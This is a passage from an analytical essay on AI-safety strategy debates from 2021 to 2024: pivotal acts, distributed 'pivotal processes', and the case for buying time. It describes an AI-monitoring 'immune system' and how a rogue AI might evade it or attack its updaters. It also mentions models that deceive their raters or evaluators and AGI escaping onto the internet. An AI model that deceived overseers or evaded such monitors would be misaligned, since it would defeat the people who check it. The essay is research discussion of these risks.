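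Ngo also predicted that shallow methods would succeed at mathematics, as they had at Go. AI systems have since become very good at mathematics, but most of them are general language models that also write software and work as agents. This fits Yudkowsky's analogy of the red and blue cars better than the specialised mathematician that Ngo imagined. These models also descend from the kind of model that Yudkowsky doubted would lead to AGI through scaling alone, although developers have since added other kinds of training.

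### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, answered Yudkowsky's list in June 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that AI could well disempower humanity, that "don't build powerful AI systems" was a very hard policy to achieve, and that the world might respond to a clear danger in a totally unproductive way. But he thought the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided, because AI could greatly reduce the risk without any particular act being decisive.

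As examples, he said aligned AI systems could speed up alignment research, demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI would need to grow explosively. He did not say what this energy consists of, but easy profits and badly secured computers would be natural examples. If aligned systems had already taken the profits and secured the computers, a hostile AI that came later would have less to exploit. Carlsmith later built a fuller plan on the same idea of many smaller gains.

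An example with invented numbers shows how such gains could add up. Suppose that for two years there is a 3 percent chance each month that someone's AI causes a catastrophe. The chance over the whole period is then 52 percent (1 − 0.97²⁴). One measure that cuts the monthly risk by a fifth lowers the total to 44 percent, which helps but is not decisive. Four such measures, each cutting the remaining monthly risk by a fifth, lower the total to 26 percent.

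Yudkowsky would say that the monthly risk does not stay at 3 percent. Suppose it rises to 20 percent for the next two years because many more actors now have AGI. The same four measures would cut it to about 8 percent, but the chance of catastrophe over those two years would still be 87 percent. Small gains are then worth having mainly if somebody uses the time to find a lasting solution.

Yudkowsky had already made this objection in his list, using the example of someone improving public debate by having GPT-4, the next model expected from OpenAI, post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter. He thought this would be "cool" but would not stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. Christiano was defending much stronger contributions. He expected that by the time AI could double the speed of AI research, it would also greatly speed up alignment research.

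Whether that research would be any good depends partly on whether people can check it. Yudkowsky had argued that humans could not verify what a very capable AI proposed, including its alignment work. Christiano replied that in almost every field of research and development, checking an answer is much easier than finding it. This is true of a bridge design or a computer program, which people can test, but less clearly true of alignment. Christiano agreed that companies could build valuable products without solving alignment, so people might not notice a bad solution until too late. He thought researchers could still learn a lot from experiments on weaker systems, even if they had to get the first critical attempt right.

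Christiano also doubted that seizing control was more realistic than politics. He argued that a laboratory strong enough to restrict powerful computers everywhere would be strong enough to dictate a new world order, and that existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thought Yudkowsky underestimated both how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world covertly and how strongly governments would respond. He admitted that strict international limits on AI would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he gave them much better odds than Yudkowsky gave human survival by any route.

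Christiano wrote that he was stating most of his disagreements without argument, so his list by itself gives readers few reasons to change their minds. But he does separate two claims that Yudkowsky's phrase "pivotal act" combines, that the world needs capable aligned AI to protect it and that this AI must perform one dramatic act. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* accepts the first claim but uses the term "AI defense system" instead, because it leaves open what form the protection takes.

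### Which disagreements depend on the speed of progress

Christiano thought the world would probably go from feeling a large impact from AI to being unrecognisable within years, possibly within months. He and Yudkowsky disagreed more about whether progress would be continuous during that time than about how fast it would be.

Yudkowsky expected AI's abilities to jump at thresholds. Until AI crossed one, companies would use it to make money in lightly regulated businesses, and the rest of the economy would carry on much as before. Then a system would acquire many abilities at once and become lethal soon afterwards. Ngo expected fewer jumps because people would fill in for whatever AI still could not do, so each improvement would add only a little. Christiano thought AI would get gradually better at improving itself through ordinary research. He expected that before any system could overpower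 humanity with nanotechnology, slightly weaker ones would already have transformed research or killed people by simpler means.

Much of the case for ordinary contributions depends on AI progressing steadily. There would then be a late period in which AI can help with alignment and its failures can alarm governments while most people are still alive to respond. Earlier systems would also be nearly as capable as the first dangerous one, so they would have some chance of guarding against it. After a sudden jump, they may be far too weak to help. Steady progress could still be too fast for politics, since an inspection treaty that takes three years to negotiate is little use if the whole transition takes one.

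Christiano asked in the comments whether he should change his mind about anything if he expected AGI sooner. He put the chance of a singularity at about 15 percent by 2030 and 40 percent by 2040. A commenter thought most of his list would still hold if his estimate were higher, but said that someone who put the chance by 2030 at 50 percent should also expect a faster transition, less competent governments, fewer useful warnings and less successful coordination. The commenter imagined that Christiano expected a slower future, in which people in 2035 would still control vast numbers of cheap, clever AI systems and minor disasters would already have persuaded policymakers to take the danger seriously.

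Christiano and Yudkowsky also looked for evidence in the AI results of late 2021. Yudkowsky thought that EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from very little practice, contradicted Christiano's view if the reported results were true. Two weeks earlier he had counted a different result as slight evidence for Christiano's view. One surprising program cannot settle their disagreement, which was about how AI will progress once it does most of the research itself.

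Even if they agreed about the speed of progress, other disagreements would remain. Useful scientific ability could come bundled with the ability to deceive people even if progress were steady, and a sudden jump wouldn't rule out a narrow system being enough. A sudden jump also doesn't answer Christiano's objection about power, because a developer far ahead of everyone else would find it easier to rule its rivals as well as to stop them.

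## Objections to one group stopping all the others, 2022 to 2024

Yudkowsky and Ngo argued mostly about whether anyone could build an AI strong enough to stop all rival projects and still control it. In April 2022 Andrew Critch, an AI researcher in Berkeley, considered how planning to stop all rivals would affect a laboratory. He expected the plan to cause harm long before the laboratory had an AI that could carry it out.

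Critch used "force" broadly, to include methods that hurt nobody. A laboratory might hack into its competitors' computers and destroy their data, or use tiny robots to wreck their chips. It might flood the public with AI-written campaigns until a competitor was legally shut down. Or it might demonstrate one of these powers and tell its competitors to shut down "or else".

### What the plan does before anyone carries it out

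To staff such a project, the laboratory has to find people who accept or at least tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Critch thought they would have trouble cooperating in good faith with other institutions, which would stop wanting to work with them. The hostility would also spread inside the laboratory. As the team grew, members would know each other less well, some would leave for other companies, and newcomers would bring doubts. Those who believed in the plan might see every doubter as someone who could betray it. If the team obtained a very powerful AI, it would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves, and people under that pressure are likely to act rashly.

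Competitors would learn of the plan from people who changed jobs. They would fear for their property, and for their safety if a raid on their hardware went wrong. They would also conclude that whoever came second would lose everything. Critch expected them to race harder and take more risks. In the example of developers A and B, who are 60 and 66 months from the dangerous level, B has to work only 10 percent faster to reach it at the same time as A. If A's plan frightens B into doing that, A loses the entire six-month lead that would have let it go carefully. B could also act first, for instance by asking a government to seize A's computers.

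Two months later Critch added that a chief executive who hires developers willing to break into other companies has to wonder whether one of them will sneak the AI out on a thumb drive and use it against him, for what the developer considers the greater good.

Critch's objection is a prediction about how people behave, and he gave no cases to support it. No leading AI company had announced a plan to stop the others, and he was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to have one. But he had met at least a dozen people who seriously thought they should, and others whose ambiguous jokes about it might frighten outsiders. Companies also race without such a plan, partly because each expects the others to handle the technology badly, so it is hard to say how much worse the plan would make things.

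### The step Critch rejects

The people Critch had met reasoned that AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers aligned it extremely carefully. They thought that if the first group to build a safe AGI allowed other projects to continue, one of those projects would probably build an unsafe AGI. They concluded that the first group should use its AGI to destroy everyone else's hardware.

Critch agreed with the first two claims, except that he wanted to replace "the group allows" with "the world allows". His main objection was that, although somebody has to prevent the unsafe project, the two claims do not show that it must be the group with the AGI, or that the group must use its AGI to do it. On the way to AGI, a company will probably develop other capabilities that surprise people. It can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had thought such things impossible or harmless,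 and those outsiders can help regulate the technology. Critch thought the advocates wrongly assumed that technologists would have to do everything themselves. He thought they also overlooked the evidence that would become available later, and what years of planning an attack would do to a laboratory's culture.

Critch is right that the conclusion does not follow from those two claims. But it is much harder to avoid if nobody else will act in time, as Yudkowsky believed. He had already rejected Ngo's similar hope that frightening demonstrations would persuade governments to act. Critch's argument persuades people who think outsiders might respond, but gives others little reason to think so.

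Critch thought humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware quickly and without explosives in an emergency, such as an AGI escaping onto the internet or an irresponsible country building one unsafely. He objected only to AGI companies planning to do this. Most people want somebody to be able to stop a dangerous driver, but few would give the job to a car manufacturer. An AGI company would also be relying on a new kind of machine that might be deceiving it.

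A laboratory that never planned a pivotal act could still become able to carry one out. Some defenders of pivotal acts thought it should then do so, because reaching that point would show that regulation had failed and that others were probably close behind. Such a laboratory would not have to recruit unscrupulous people or keep a plan secret for years, but it would have to judge quickly and correctly that its AI was safe. Critch thought a team under that pressure would do this badly.

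### Acts, outcomes and processes

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (June 2022), Critch agreed with Yudkowsky that humanity needs a large change of course, but he objected to getting the whole change from a single person, institution or AI system. He introduced the terms "pivotal outcome" for the result and "pivotal process" for the way people reach it.

A pivotal outcome is a state of the world that makes a big positive difference to humanity's future. Critch's example was an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet is much more secure and a network of devices can disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI by burning out its electronics with electromagnetic pulses. Creating this system would be a pivotal act if one institution built all of it and imposed it on everyone, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each did a part, with some designing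 the devices and others installing them in their own territory.

Critch thought the process was safer because it could change the world piece by piece rather than all at once. He also thought it was easier in some ways, since nobody would alarm others by preparing to change the world alone, and no laboratory would have to staff itself with people who think like villains.

Critch quoted Yudkowsky's passage arguing that no AI weak enough to be safe could stop all the others, and called it correct and important. But he thought that because any single actor strong enough to do the job would be dangerous, no single actor should try. He also admitted that a process requires solving a great many coordination problems, and that humanity might not manage it. He added that the immune system needed many more details and improvements before it would be enough.

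### What a distributed process would have to do

Yudkowsky asked for those missing details in the first comment under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He wanted to know who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He suspected the answer was a global dictatorship. He said he had talked about burning all GPUs in order to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that Critch's plan sounded gentler only because it was vaguer.

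A commenter who builds hardware and software systems tried to design the monitoring. Many computers would inspect internet traffic and send alarms, in a fixed format, to a supervisor that attackers could not reach directly. A person would review each alarm before anyone acted on it. An intruder who took over one of the inspecting computers could do little more than send false alarms or suppress real ones. But the commenter doubted that anyone could say what evidence of a rogue AI looks like, and noted that a detector can miss one even if nobody has hacked it. The commenter saw a worse problem with the pulse devices, believing they would still need a conventional explosive, so using one against a suspected rogue AI in China or Russia would look much like firing a missile into the country.

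Another reader argued that an imprecise detector would shut down everyone's computers if it reacted quickly and let a rogue AI past if it reacted slowly. A precise detector that nobody updated would have to recognise AI systems that did not exist when engineers built it. If engineers kept updating it, a rogue AI could attack the update process, including the engineers.

These problems come from the outcome, so a single laboratory that built the same immune system would face all of them too. A process also requires agreement. One reader said that the advantages of a process do not matter if nobody can describe one that works, and knew of no plan as concrete as removing the hardware. Critch's case is therefore strongest as a reason to look for a process, and offers little evidence about whether a workable one exists.

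### Whether "pivotal act" means taking over

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, thought the debate had narrowed the term "pivotal act" too much, because such an act did not have to destroy anyone's property. In his preferred example, copied human thinkers like those in Arbital's brain-scanning case would monitor AI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. This is gentler than melting GPUs, but the thinkers would still watch everyone and stop some of them without consent, so much of Critch's worry about fear and mistrust would remain.

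Bensinger was willing to choose a process if it turned out to be best, but he did not want to rule out pivotal acts from the start. He expected that something fairly sudden and local would be necessary. He also worried that a plan with many actors and steps would hide the part that was supposed to save the world, making mistakes harder to spot, and that a committee might slow a promising project until it failed.

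He also questioned the word "safer", because a cautious rule can make people less likely to cause a disaster themselves but make disaster more likely overall. He argued that when American regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they prevented some harm from bad tests but allowed much more harm from the virus. Bensinger welcomed friendly ways of slowing the whole field. But he expected careful projects to be slower than careless ones already, and thought that extra steps at the end, when a careful group was aligning its AGI, would use up time it could not spare. He wanted to delay AGI's arrival and protect the careful developer's lead time, so a process that delayed everyone equally would satisfy him, but not one that only careful developers joined.

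Bensinger's main complaint was about stigma. He argued that if someone sees a 10 percent chance that humanity will need a pivotal act, making the subject shameful would mean giving up on the cases in which it does. His critic put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at 2 to 5 percent, and thought that LessWrong stigmatized gentler proposals instead. Bensinger gave pivotal processes about the same odds, if the future was saved at all, and suggested that each side publicly encourage people to take the other's option seriously.

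### How the term steers people

The critic also thought that the definition limits what people consider. For example, it leaves out a process with an 80 percent chance of persuading a fifth of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. If each year's fifth comes from those not yet persuaded, an average of about 58 percent would be persuaded after five years (1 − 0.84⁵). No single year's progress would count as pivotal, but the total could change the field. Yudkowsky could reply that the remaining 42 percent would be more than enough to destroy the world.

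In the discussion of *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, the commenter who complained that the term encourages heroic plans also wanted to drop it because "find the pivotal act" replaces the messy problem of reducing AI risk with a tidy one that may be harder. The commenter challenged readers to name any pivotal acts from the last three billion years, and suggested that safety could instead come from many ordinary pressures. For instance, developers might find that aligned systems perform and sell better, and gradually change the field without any event that people recognise as important at the time. The commenter did not claim that such pressures would be enough.

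A defender replied that AGI is new, so a lack of precedents is weak evidence. The post's author was more sympathetic, and suggested that people who dislike the idea should stop using the term instead of weakening its meaning. But the author valued the question behind it. Many plans sound helpful, but some would not get humanity out of danger even if people carried them all out together.

The term may also draw attention away from people and toward machines. *We should think about the pivotal act again*, a forum post written after GPT-5's release in 2025, asks what would stop people from building new GPUs after the old ones burned. To prevent that, the AI or its owners would have to keep control for as long as anyone wanted to rebuild.

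### Pressure to launch from within

Thomas Cederborg's *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* (October 2024) uses a deliberately favourable scenario to argue that even if one group permanently removed every competitor, it might still move quickly.

In his story, people with artificially enhanced intelligence keep improving the enhancement method, giving each new version to only a quarter of the group as a precaution. They eventually build a limited AI that runs their minds as software and gives them unlimited time to work, with no threat from other projects. It also keeps everyone calm and sane, and guarantees that any AI they build later will have exactly the goals they choose. They plan to use the time to choose those goals for a sovereign AI, which will act on its own and reshape the world. They can launch it by majority vote, and they can also vote to take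 away the voting rights of anyone the enhancement has harmed.

A popular proposal for the sovereign AI's goals already exists. Nobody has found anything wrong with it, and the plan is to study it for as long as necessary. Then the newest quarter of the group realise that the latest enhancement has changed their values, and that they now care about something that matters to nobody else. If the others find out, they may take away the quarter's votes, leaving it no influence over details such as how the AI settles disagreements or who can switch it off. The quarter's best chance of keeping that influence is to launch the AI before anyone notices.

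In a group of 100, the 25 most recently enhanced people would need 26 votes from the other 75 for a majority. They are the cleverest people in the group and probably very persuasive. They also have a good argument, because they can truthfully warn that a future enhancement might produce a powerful mind with alien values that hides the change, as their own enhancement just did. If the vote passes, the group launches an AI whose goals nobody has properly examined.

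The limited AI will make sure that the sovereign AI pursues those goals, so a mistake in them would be disastrous. Cederborg's example is a version of Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", the idea that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought longer. This version turned out to give extra power to people who want to hurt others, which nobody noticed for years. Cederborg also doubts that people who are good at building an AI to a specification would be equally good at finding faults in the specification.

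The scenario affects the three kinds of time differently. The group's lead time is unlimited, because no competitor can ever catch up. But lead time only allows a developer to wait, and the newest quarter do not want to wait. The group also has the best possible end time, with brilliant researchers and no outside deadline, until the vote ends it. The first dangerous system is not delayed, since a limited AI this powerful would have been catastrophic if misaligned. Only the sovereign AI can be delayed, and only until the newest quarter win their vote.

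How long that takes does not depend on how long the research needs. If the chance of somebody discovering the changed values were 5 percent each month (an invented figure), the secret would have only a 54 percent chance of lasting a year (0.95¹²), so the newest quarter would want to launch within months.

The argument also works without hidden changes of values. In Cederborg's second example, a large population of ordinary people controls the limited AI and can launch a sovereign AI with a two-thirds majority. One side has enough votes today, but its share shrinks every year. If it has 70 percent and loses half a point a year, it has less than seven years to launch the AI it wants, and it may decide to take the risk before then.

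Cederborg admits that every detail he adds makes the first scenario less likely. He uses it to refute the belief that a powerful AI that removes all rivals must leave plenty of time to choose goals, and one plausible exception is enough to refute it. The scenario does not show how often this would happen. The second example is more credible as a forecast because it requires only a vote and a majority that fears losing the next one.

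The original title of Cederborg's post said that a pivotal act AI might not buy much time. One reader objected that an act that does not buy ample time is not pivotal. Another pointed out that Arbital's own brain-scanning example could also end in failure, but Cederborg still changed the title. His remedy was to start looking for flaws in proposed goals now, since researchers can rule out bad goals without having found a good one.

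Goertzel's Nanny would rule for a fixed 200 years, so no faction could bring the launch forward by winning a vote. Cederborg's groups lack this protection. Such a group could commit to a fixed term, provided it did so before anyone knew who would benefit from an early launch. But it would then have to wait out the term even if its limited AI turned out to have a serious flaw.

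## The 2022 case for moving alignment researchers to buying time

In November 2022, seven months after Critch warned about laboratories that plan to stop everyone else, Thomas Larsen, Akash Wasil and Olivia Jimenez argued that alignment researchers should buy time, mostly by persuasion. They had until recently encouraged nearly every technical person they met to work on the core problems of alignment, but now thought many of these people should try to delay AGI instead. People would do all the work, by explaining the danger to AI researchers, testing models for dangerous behaviour and helping laboratories cooperate. AI systems would only be assistants that made the extra time more useful.

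The three expected AGI in 5 to 15 years and thought that current approaches to alignment would probably fail. They estimated that about 20 percent of alignment researchers were buying time and wanted that share to rise to between 40 and 60 percent. For community-builders, who recruit people into the field, they suggested an increase from about 10 percent to between 20 and 40 percent.

### Four reasons to switch

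Their simplest reason was that someone who delays AGI by a year gives every alignment researcher another year to work, while someone who spends that year on alignment research adds only their own work.

They also valued end time above other time, because by then the field would be larger, understand the problem better and have AI assistants. They guessed that a year with such assistants would be worth 5 to 10 ordinary years, provided that the assistants speed up alignment more than they speed up AI development, or that people can still hold development back once the assistants exist.

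A delay caused by laboratories publishing less or losing a few researchers has fewer of these benefits, because most of the extra time comes before the assistants are available. The authors also conceded that moving people out of alignment research would slow the growth in understanding that made the last year so attractive.

The authors also thought the best alignment researchers might be more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one. Alignment research needs people who can invent ideas with little guidance and stay confused for long periods. Buying time needs people who can strengthen existing ideas, design experiments and explain things well, which many more people can do. A median researcher could therefore give up a modest research career to gain time for the best ones. The authors most wanted to move people who had tried alignment for years without a promising idea. They were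 less sure about moving beginners, because it is easy to tell who is in the top 10 or 20 percent but extremely hard to tell which of the top 10 percent will become exceptional.

Finally, they expected side benefits from a lab taking the danger seriously. It would trust other labs more, move some of its own staff to safety, and spend more to make its systems safe. They estimated that if OpenAI or DeepMind built AGI within a few years, each of several known safety measures would have only about a 20 percent chance of being used.

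In a footnote, they estimated that an hour of an alignment researcher's time would buy an average of 1.5 to 5 quality-adjusted hours of research. They called some of their assumptions conservative. But they were still revising the calculation and did not publish it with the post, so readers could not see the assumptions behind the estimate.

### What they wanted people to do

The authors believed that when AGI arrives depends largely on how worried the leaders and researchers of AI laboratories are, and on whether they have something practical to do about it. Worried laboratories would do less research on making AI more capable, share fewer of their discoveries, make agreements with each other and hesitate before releasing a model. As an example of the effect of sharing, they said that Google's language model PaLM would have been about 15 percent slower without a published technique.

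Their follow-up, *Ways to buy time*, proposed seven main kinds of work:

- Explain the case for AI risk to researchers at the leading laboratories, in talks and in private conversations that address each person's doubts.
- Write versions of the case that use experiments on present-day systems. Earlier papers, for instance, had shown AI agents that seemed to learn one goal in training but had actually learned another.
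- Demonstrate dangerous abilities and failures of alignment in real models.
- Find flaws in the alignment methods that laboratories expect to rely on. Critics had already argued that when developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, they reward it for deceiving the people who rate it.
- Bring alignment researchers and AGI researchers together at retreats, conferences and training programmes.
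- Support the safety and governance teams inside the laboratories, or join them.
- Develop safety standards that could spread from one laboratory to the next. Anthropic had promised not to publish research that pushed capabilities beyond the state of the art, and OpenAI had promised to stop competing and help if another project came close to AGI first.

The authors thought outreach, demonstrations and meetings mattered most, but they did not want all three to have the most people. They thought one or two very capable teams could run all the meetings the field needed, while five or more could work on demonstrations.

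They particularly liked Beth Barnes's work on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do things that would make it a threat. Her team was at the Alignment Research Center, Christiano's nonprofit, and later became the independent organisation METR. If the team found that a new model could change the world and deceived people in certain situations, the laboratory could postpone the release and work with the team to fix the problem. Ideally, the result would be so convincing that several laboratories slowed down, perhaps for years.

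Such an evaluation buys end time only if the lab agrees to the tests, the tests detect the danger, and the lab accepts the delay. The tests also have to happen early enough, because a model that can deceive its makers may cause damage before release.

Almost everything on the list was aimed at laboratories and researchers. A commenter under the first post thought the authors had overlooked governments, which have the money and legal power to slow companies that ignore persuasion. Because an agreement between competing companies to hold back a product can break competition law, the commenter suggested changing how officials apply that law or making the agreements through an industry standards body. The authors had said they knew less about government than about technical research.

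### How much delay one person has to cause

*Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (Akash, 2022) made the case on the Effective Altruism Forum, and a commenter called Emrik put the argument as a formula. If AI that transforms the world is *n* years away, an average alignment researcher who works on alignment until then contributes *n* years of research. If that researcher instead delays the AI by *m* years, and *p* researchers use the extra time, those researchers contribute *m* × *p* years. Buying time is better when *m* × *p* is greater than *n*.

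With ten years left and 300 researchers, *m* must exceed 10 ÷ 300 of a year, or about 12 days. To break even, each day a researcher spends on buying time has to delay AI by a little under five minutes. A single success can be enough for a team to do better than that. Five people who work on an evaluation for two years spend ten years of research time. If the evaluation delays the whole field by a month, the 300 researchers gain a combined 25 years of research time.

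Linch, another commenter, agreed with the intuition but could not reconcile it with a rough count of the people involved. There were perhaps 300 alignment researchers in the world and 30,000 people trying to make AI more capable. If somebody who works on delay for ten years cancels out the work of one average capabilities researcher, the field loses one part in 30,000 of its effort, and AI arrives 3,650 ÷ 30,000 days late. That is 0.12 days, or about three hours, while the break-even point is 12 days. You would have to be 100 times better at buying time than at alignment research to justify the switch. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* counts 100,000 capabilities researchers and 300 alignment researchers, which would make the delay less than an hour and require you to be more than 300 times better.

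Emrik replied that the number of people building AI should cancel out, because a larger number makes both alignment research and delay less likely to succeed. The number does drop out of the formula once you know *m*, but Linch was asking how hard it is to achieve a given *m*, and that does depend on the number. If alignment researchers found a cheap method, Linch said, laboratories would gladly install it like any free software. Asking thousands of people to stop doing what they want to do, and are often paid to do, gets harder as their number grows. Emrik answered that a good argument can also reach more people in a larger field.

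Linch's calculation describes someone who persuades colleagues to leave the field one at a time. Gaining 12 days this way would require keeping 100 average capabilities researchers out of the field for the whole decade. An evaluation that stops a release, or a policy that keeps a whole laboratory's discoveries secret, affects many people at once. So the calculation is a good reason to doubt small-scale persuasion but a weaker reason to doubt the evaluations project. It also shows that the case for buying time depends on a few large successes, which are difficult to predict.

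The authors' claim about exceptional researchers also changes the delay needed to break even. Max Clarke guessed in the same discussion that only about 30 people were really advancing alignment. If each is worth 50 median researchers, the 300 do as much work as 1,770 median ones (270 + 30 × 50). A median researcher who switches gives up ten years of median work and breaks even by delaying AI for two days. One of the 30 gives up fifty times as much and would have to delay AI by more than three months. The case for switching is therefore much stronger for the median researcher, although two days is still about 17 times the delay that Linch's calculation allows.

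The unpublished estimate of 1.5 to 5 hours can be checked in a similar way. If all 300 researchers were equally good and every year equally valuable, it would mean that one person could delay AI by 18 to 61 days in ten years. Raising the share of time-buyers from 20 to 50 percent would add 90 people, who would together delay AI by 4.5 to 15 years. The estimate was adjusted for quality, so a shorter delay would be enough if it came at the end. If every month at the end counts as ten, the 90 people would need to gain 5 to 18 months. The total would be smaller still because the estimate was for the next hour of work, and later recruits would presumably find less to do.

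Moving people also leaves fewer researchers to use the extra time. If half of the 300 switch, the delay the next person must add to break even doubles from 12 days to 24. If all researchers are equally good and each time-buyer adds the same delay, moving more than half of them is never optimal in the model, however effective they are at buying time. The upper end of the authors' range therefore depends on their claim that most of the people who switch were contributing little to alignment.

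Emrik also argued that a useful alignment idea found today makes other people's research more efficient for years, so early research may be worth more than the formula implies. Influence may also be as unequal as research talent, Emrik added, because well-known people attract most of the attention. Emrik had at first found the multiplier argument more persuasive than almost anything else on the forum, but later became much less optimistic about it, though still thought it deserved serious attention.

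### Whether the switch would do harm

The formula assumes that an unsuccessful attempt to buy time has no effect. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, expected most attempts to do damage. He replied to Larsen and colleagues that the world would be a lot worse if more people followed their advice, although buying time was among the best things he could think of doing with his own life.

Habryka worried first about how advocacy affects the advocates. He thought a community that spent most of its time convincing others would quickly lose its ability to think clearly, especially if its members were young and had not yet worked through the arguments themselves. People who want influence are tempted to exaggerate or lie, which drives away honest people and confuses everyone about what alignment means. A reader asked why they should not give up a little integrity while the world was at stake and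 recover it afterwards. Habryka replied that people who become slightly less honest also care slightly less about honesty, so they may never recover it. He added that the group still had to solve alignment, where small errors of judgement have serious consequences.

He also thought persuasion could speed AI up. People who learn how powerful AGI will be often want to help build it, to have a say in how the world uses it. Safety-minded people had joined AI companies to gain influence, and in his view had mostly helped them go faster. Researchers had recast the arguments to fit the format of machine-learning papers, and readers concluded that alignment meant teaching moral philosophy to an AI, or that OpenAI had already aligned its language models.

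Habryka thought even a general concern about safety could backfire. He expected people to start fighting over who controls AI, and governments to pass clumsy rules. He compared this to nuclear power, which he thought heavy regulation had not made safer. He guessed that a law requiring transparent AI systems would probably produce less transparent ones.

These are predictions, and Habryka wrote them quickly in what he called a rant. The history he cites is also open to interpretation, since nobody knows how fast the companies would have moved without their safety-minded staff. A defender of the post pointed out that it had not asked anybody to work on capabilities to gain influence. Another commenter thought Habryka undervalued safety culture, meaning habits such as looking for failures in advance and distrusting simple explanations of accidents. If those habits spread, they would help even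 if nobody slowed down. Habryka agreed that the habits would be good but called them sanity, and he doubted that outreach would teach them.

In *Ways to buy time*, the authors largely gave way to Habryka. They said they shared many of his concerns, wanted people to understand them deeply before starting, and asked people to contact them before doing anything risky. They also wrote that much of the work would succeed only if the people doing it understood the dangers well and could notice when they were speeding AI up or losing the ability to think straight. Habryka had most feared large numbers of people without these qualities. The authors were still enthusiastic about more people considering the work, but it is hard to see how a field of a few hundred could move a third of its researchers under those conditions.

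Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, was harsher. He suspected that anyone the post could persuade to switch was probably unsuited to ambitious work on delay. The post read to him like a reinvention of AI governance by people who had not looked at what the field already knew. He thought the valuable people were those who understood both alignment and strategy, and that an influx of people who understood neither could easily do harm. Habryka defended the post on one point, saying that everybody was confused about governance and that newcomers could contribute without reading much of the literature, but he agreed with most of Kulveit's comment.

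Several readers compared how each kind of work can go wrong. Clarke argued that a failed alignment researcher usually has no effect, whereas clumsy outreach can make AI researchers less willing to cooperate with anyone concerned about safety. Another commenter replied that alignment research had dangers too, since efforts that began as alignment work, such as OpenAI, had often ended up making AI more capable.

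The authors had already considered a different danger, that delaying the careful laboratories would let less careful ones overtake them. They answered that some measures would bind newcomers too. If outside audits of AI systems became normal, talented people might refuse to work for a company that did not allow them. The authors also thought that most of the danger came from having no solution to alignment. For a better chance of finding one, they would accept a somewhat greater chance that AGI was built by a developer who was less careful or whose values they did not share. Larsen still considered the risk of being overtaken the strongest argument against buying time.

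### Shah's objection to scale

The main critical comment under the list of interventions came from Rohin Shah, who worked on alignment at DeepMind. He disagreed with about half of the proposals because he expected people to carry them out badly. He supported the other half but thought people should do them by joining a safety or governance team at a laboratory. Those teams were already doing this work and knew what their employers would accept.

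Shah had asked at least 19 people to make a case for working on alignment, and only two gave arguments that he did not think were clearly flawed. One argued that the risk was more than trivially likely, and the other that it was speculative but worth investigating. He guessed that about 50 people in the world could pass his test. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, seemed to do what its users wanted whenever it could. Many of the people Shah asked had trouble explaining why a larger version would stop doing so.

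Shah was the only judge in this test, and he admitted that the figure of 50 was guesswork. One reader thought they could learn to make a convincing case in one to three months. Measure is unceasing's *A basic argument for AI risk* (2022) quotes Shah's numbers with surprise and offers an argument written in 45 minutes. Its premises are that an entity of godlike intelligence would be frightening and that people will hand more and more responsibility to AI each decade. It concludes that work on steering such systems has a high expected value, because nobody can guarantee that they will be friendly and so many people would be affected. The essay mentions that a system might seem helpful until it became hard to stop, but does not explain why this would happen with a successor of InstructGPT, so Shah would probably still have asked his question.

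Shah thought it was a poor argument for mass outreach to say that a "mass delusion of incorrect beliefs" might frighten people into slowing down and that the extra years would help. People who misunderstand the danger may guard against the wrong thing. For example, they might agree to keep AI away from nuclear weapons, then ignore warnings about general-purpose models because nobody was using those for anything so dangerous. Shah expected the public demonstration that spread most widely to dominate the discussion, whether or not it was the most accurate.

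Another participant defended the proposal. He argued that some people are better at explaining than at research, and that it is valuable for people to sense that the risk is real, even if they cannot defend this in detail. Shah agreed that this mattered, but his main claim was that a few people could do this work well and hundreds could not. The defender eventually accepted that most of the work would not absorb large numbers of people. They still disagreed mainly about the recommended scale, which for a field of 300 meant 60 to 120 additional people.

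### Grace's case for considering a slowdown

In December 2022 Katja Grace asked more broadly, in an essay for AI Impacts, why people who feared AI had given so little thought to slowing it down. If you expect someone to build a machine that seizes the world and kills everyone, you can try to build a harmless one that seizes it first, or you can try to prevent anyone from building such machines. According to Grace, people had spent fifteen years on the ambitious task of designing a perfectly good superintelligence, but laughed at the idea of coordinating large numbers of people as unrealistic. She wanted them to judge both by the same standard.

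Grace listed several valuable technologies that countries had restrained, including nuclear power, geoengineering and human cloning, although many people assumed that nobody could do this. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many countries gave up genetically modifying humans without signing a treaty to do so, and China imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies. Useful inventions can also be delayed without any opposition. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

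The examples show that restraint sometimes happens. They are weaker evidence about how likely it is for AI, because few of these technologies offered companies and governments such large rewards so soon. Grace thought the right comparison depends on how dangerous AI is. If building it would probably kill the builder, it belongs with the many useless machines that nobody makes, and accurate information might be enough to stop people. She did not think coordination always requires a treaty, since people everywhere avoid eating sand because they have no reason to eat it.

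She used a simple game to show that competition does not always mean everyone should hurry. Two players each own ten units of value. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other owns. With no risk of disaster, this is an arms race, and you should build regardless of what the other player does. But suppose there is a 50 percent chance that everything is destroyed if one or both players build. If the other player holds back, building gives you an average of −1, and holding back gives you 0. If the other player builds, you lose 6 on average by building too and 10 by holding back. Your best choice is then to match the other player, as in Carlsmith's later example of two countries.

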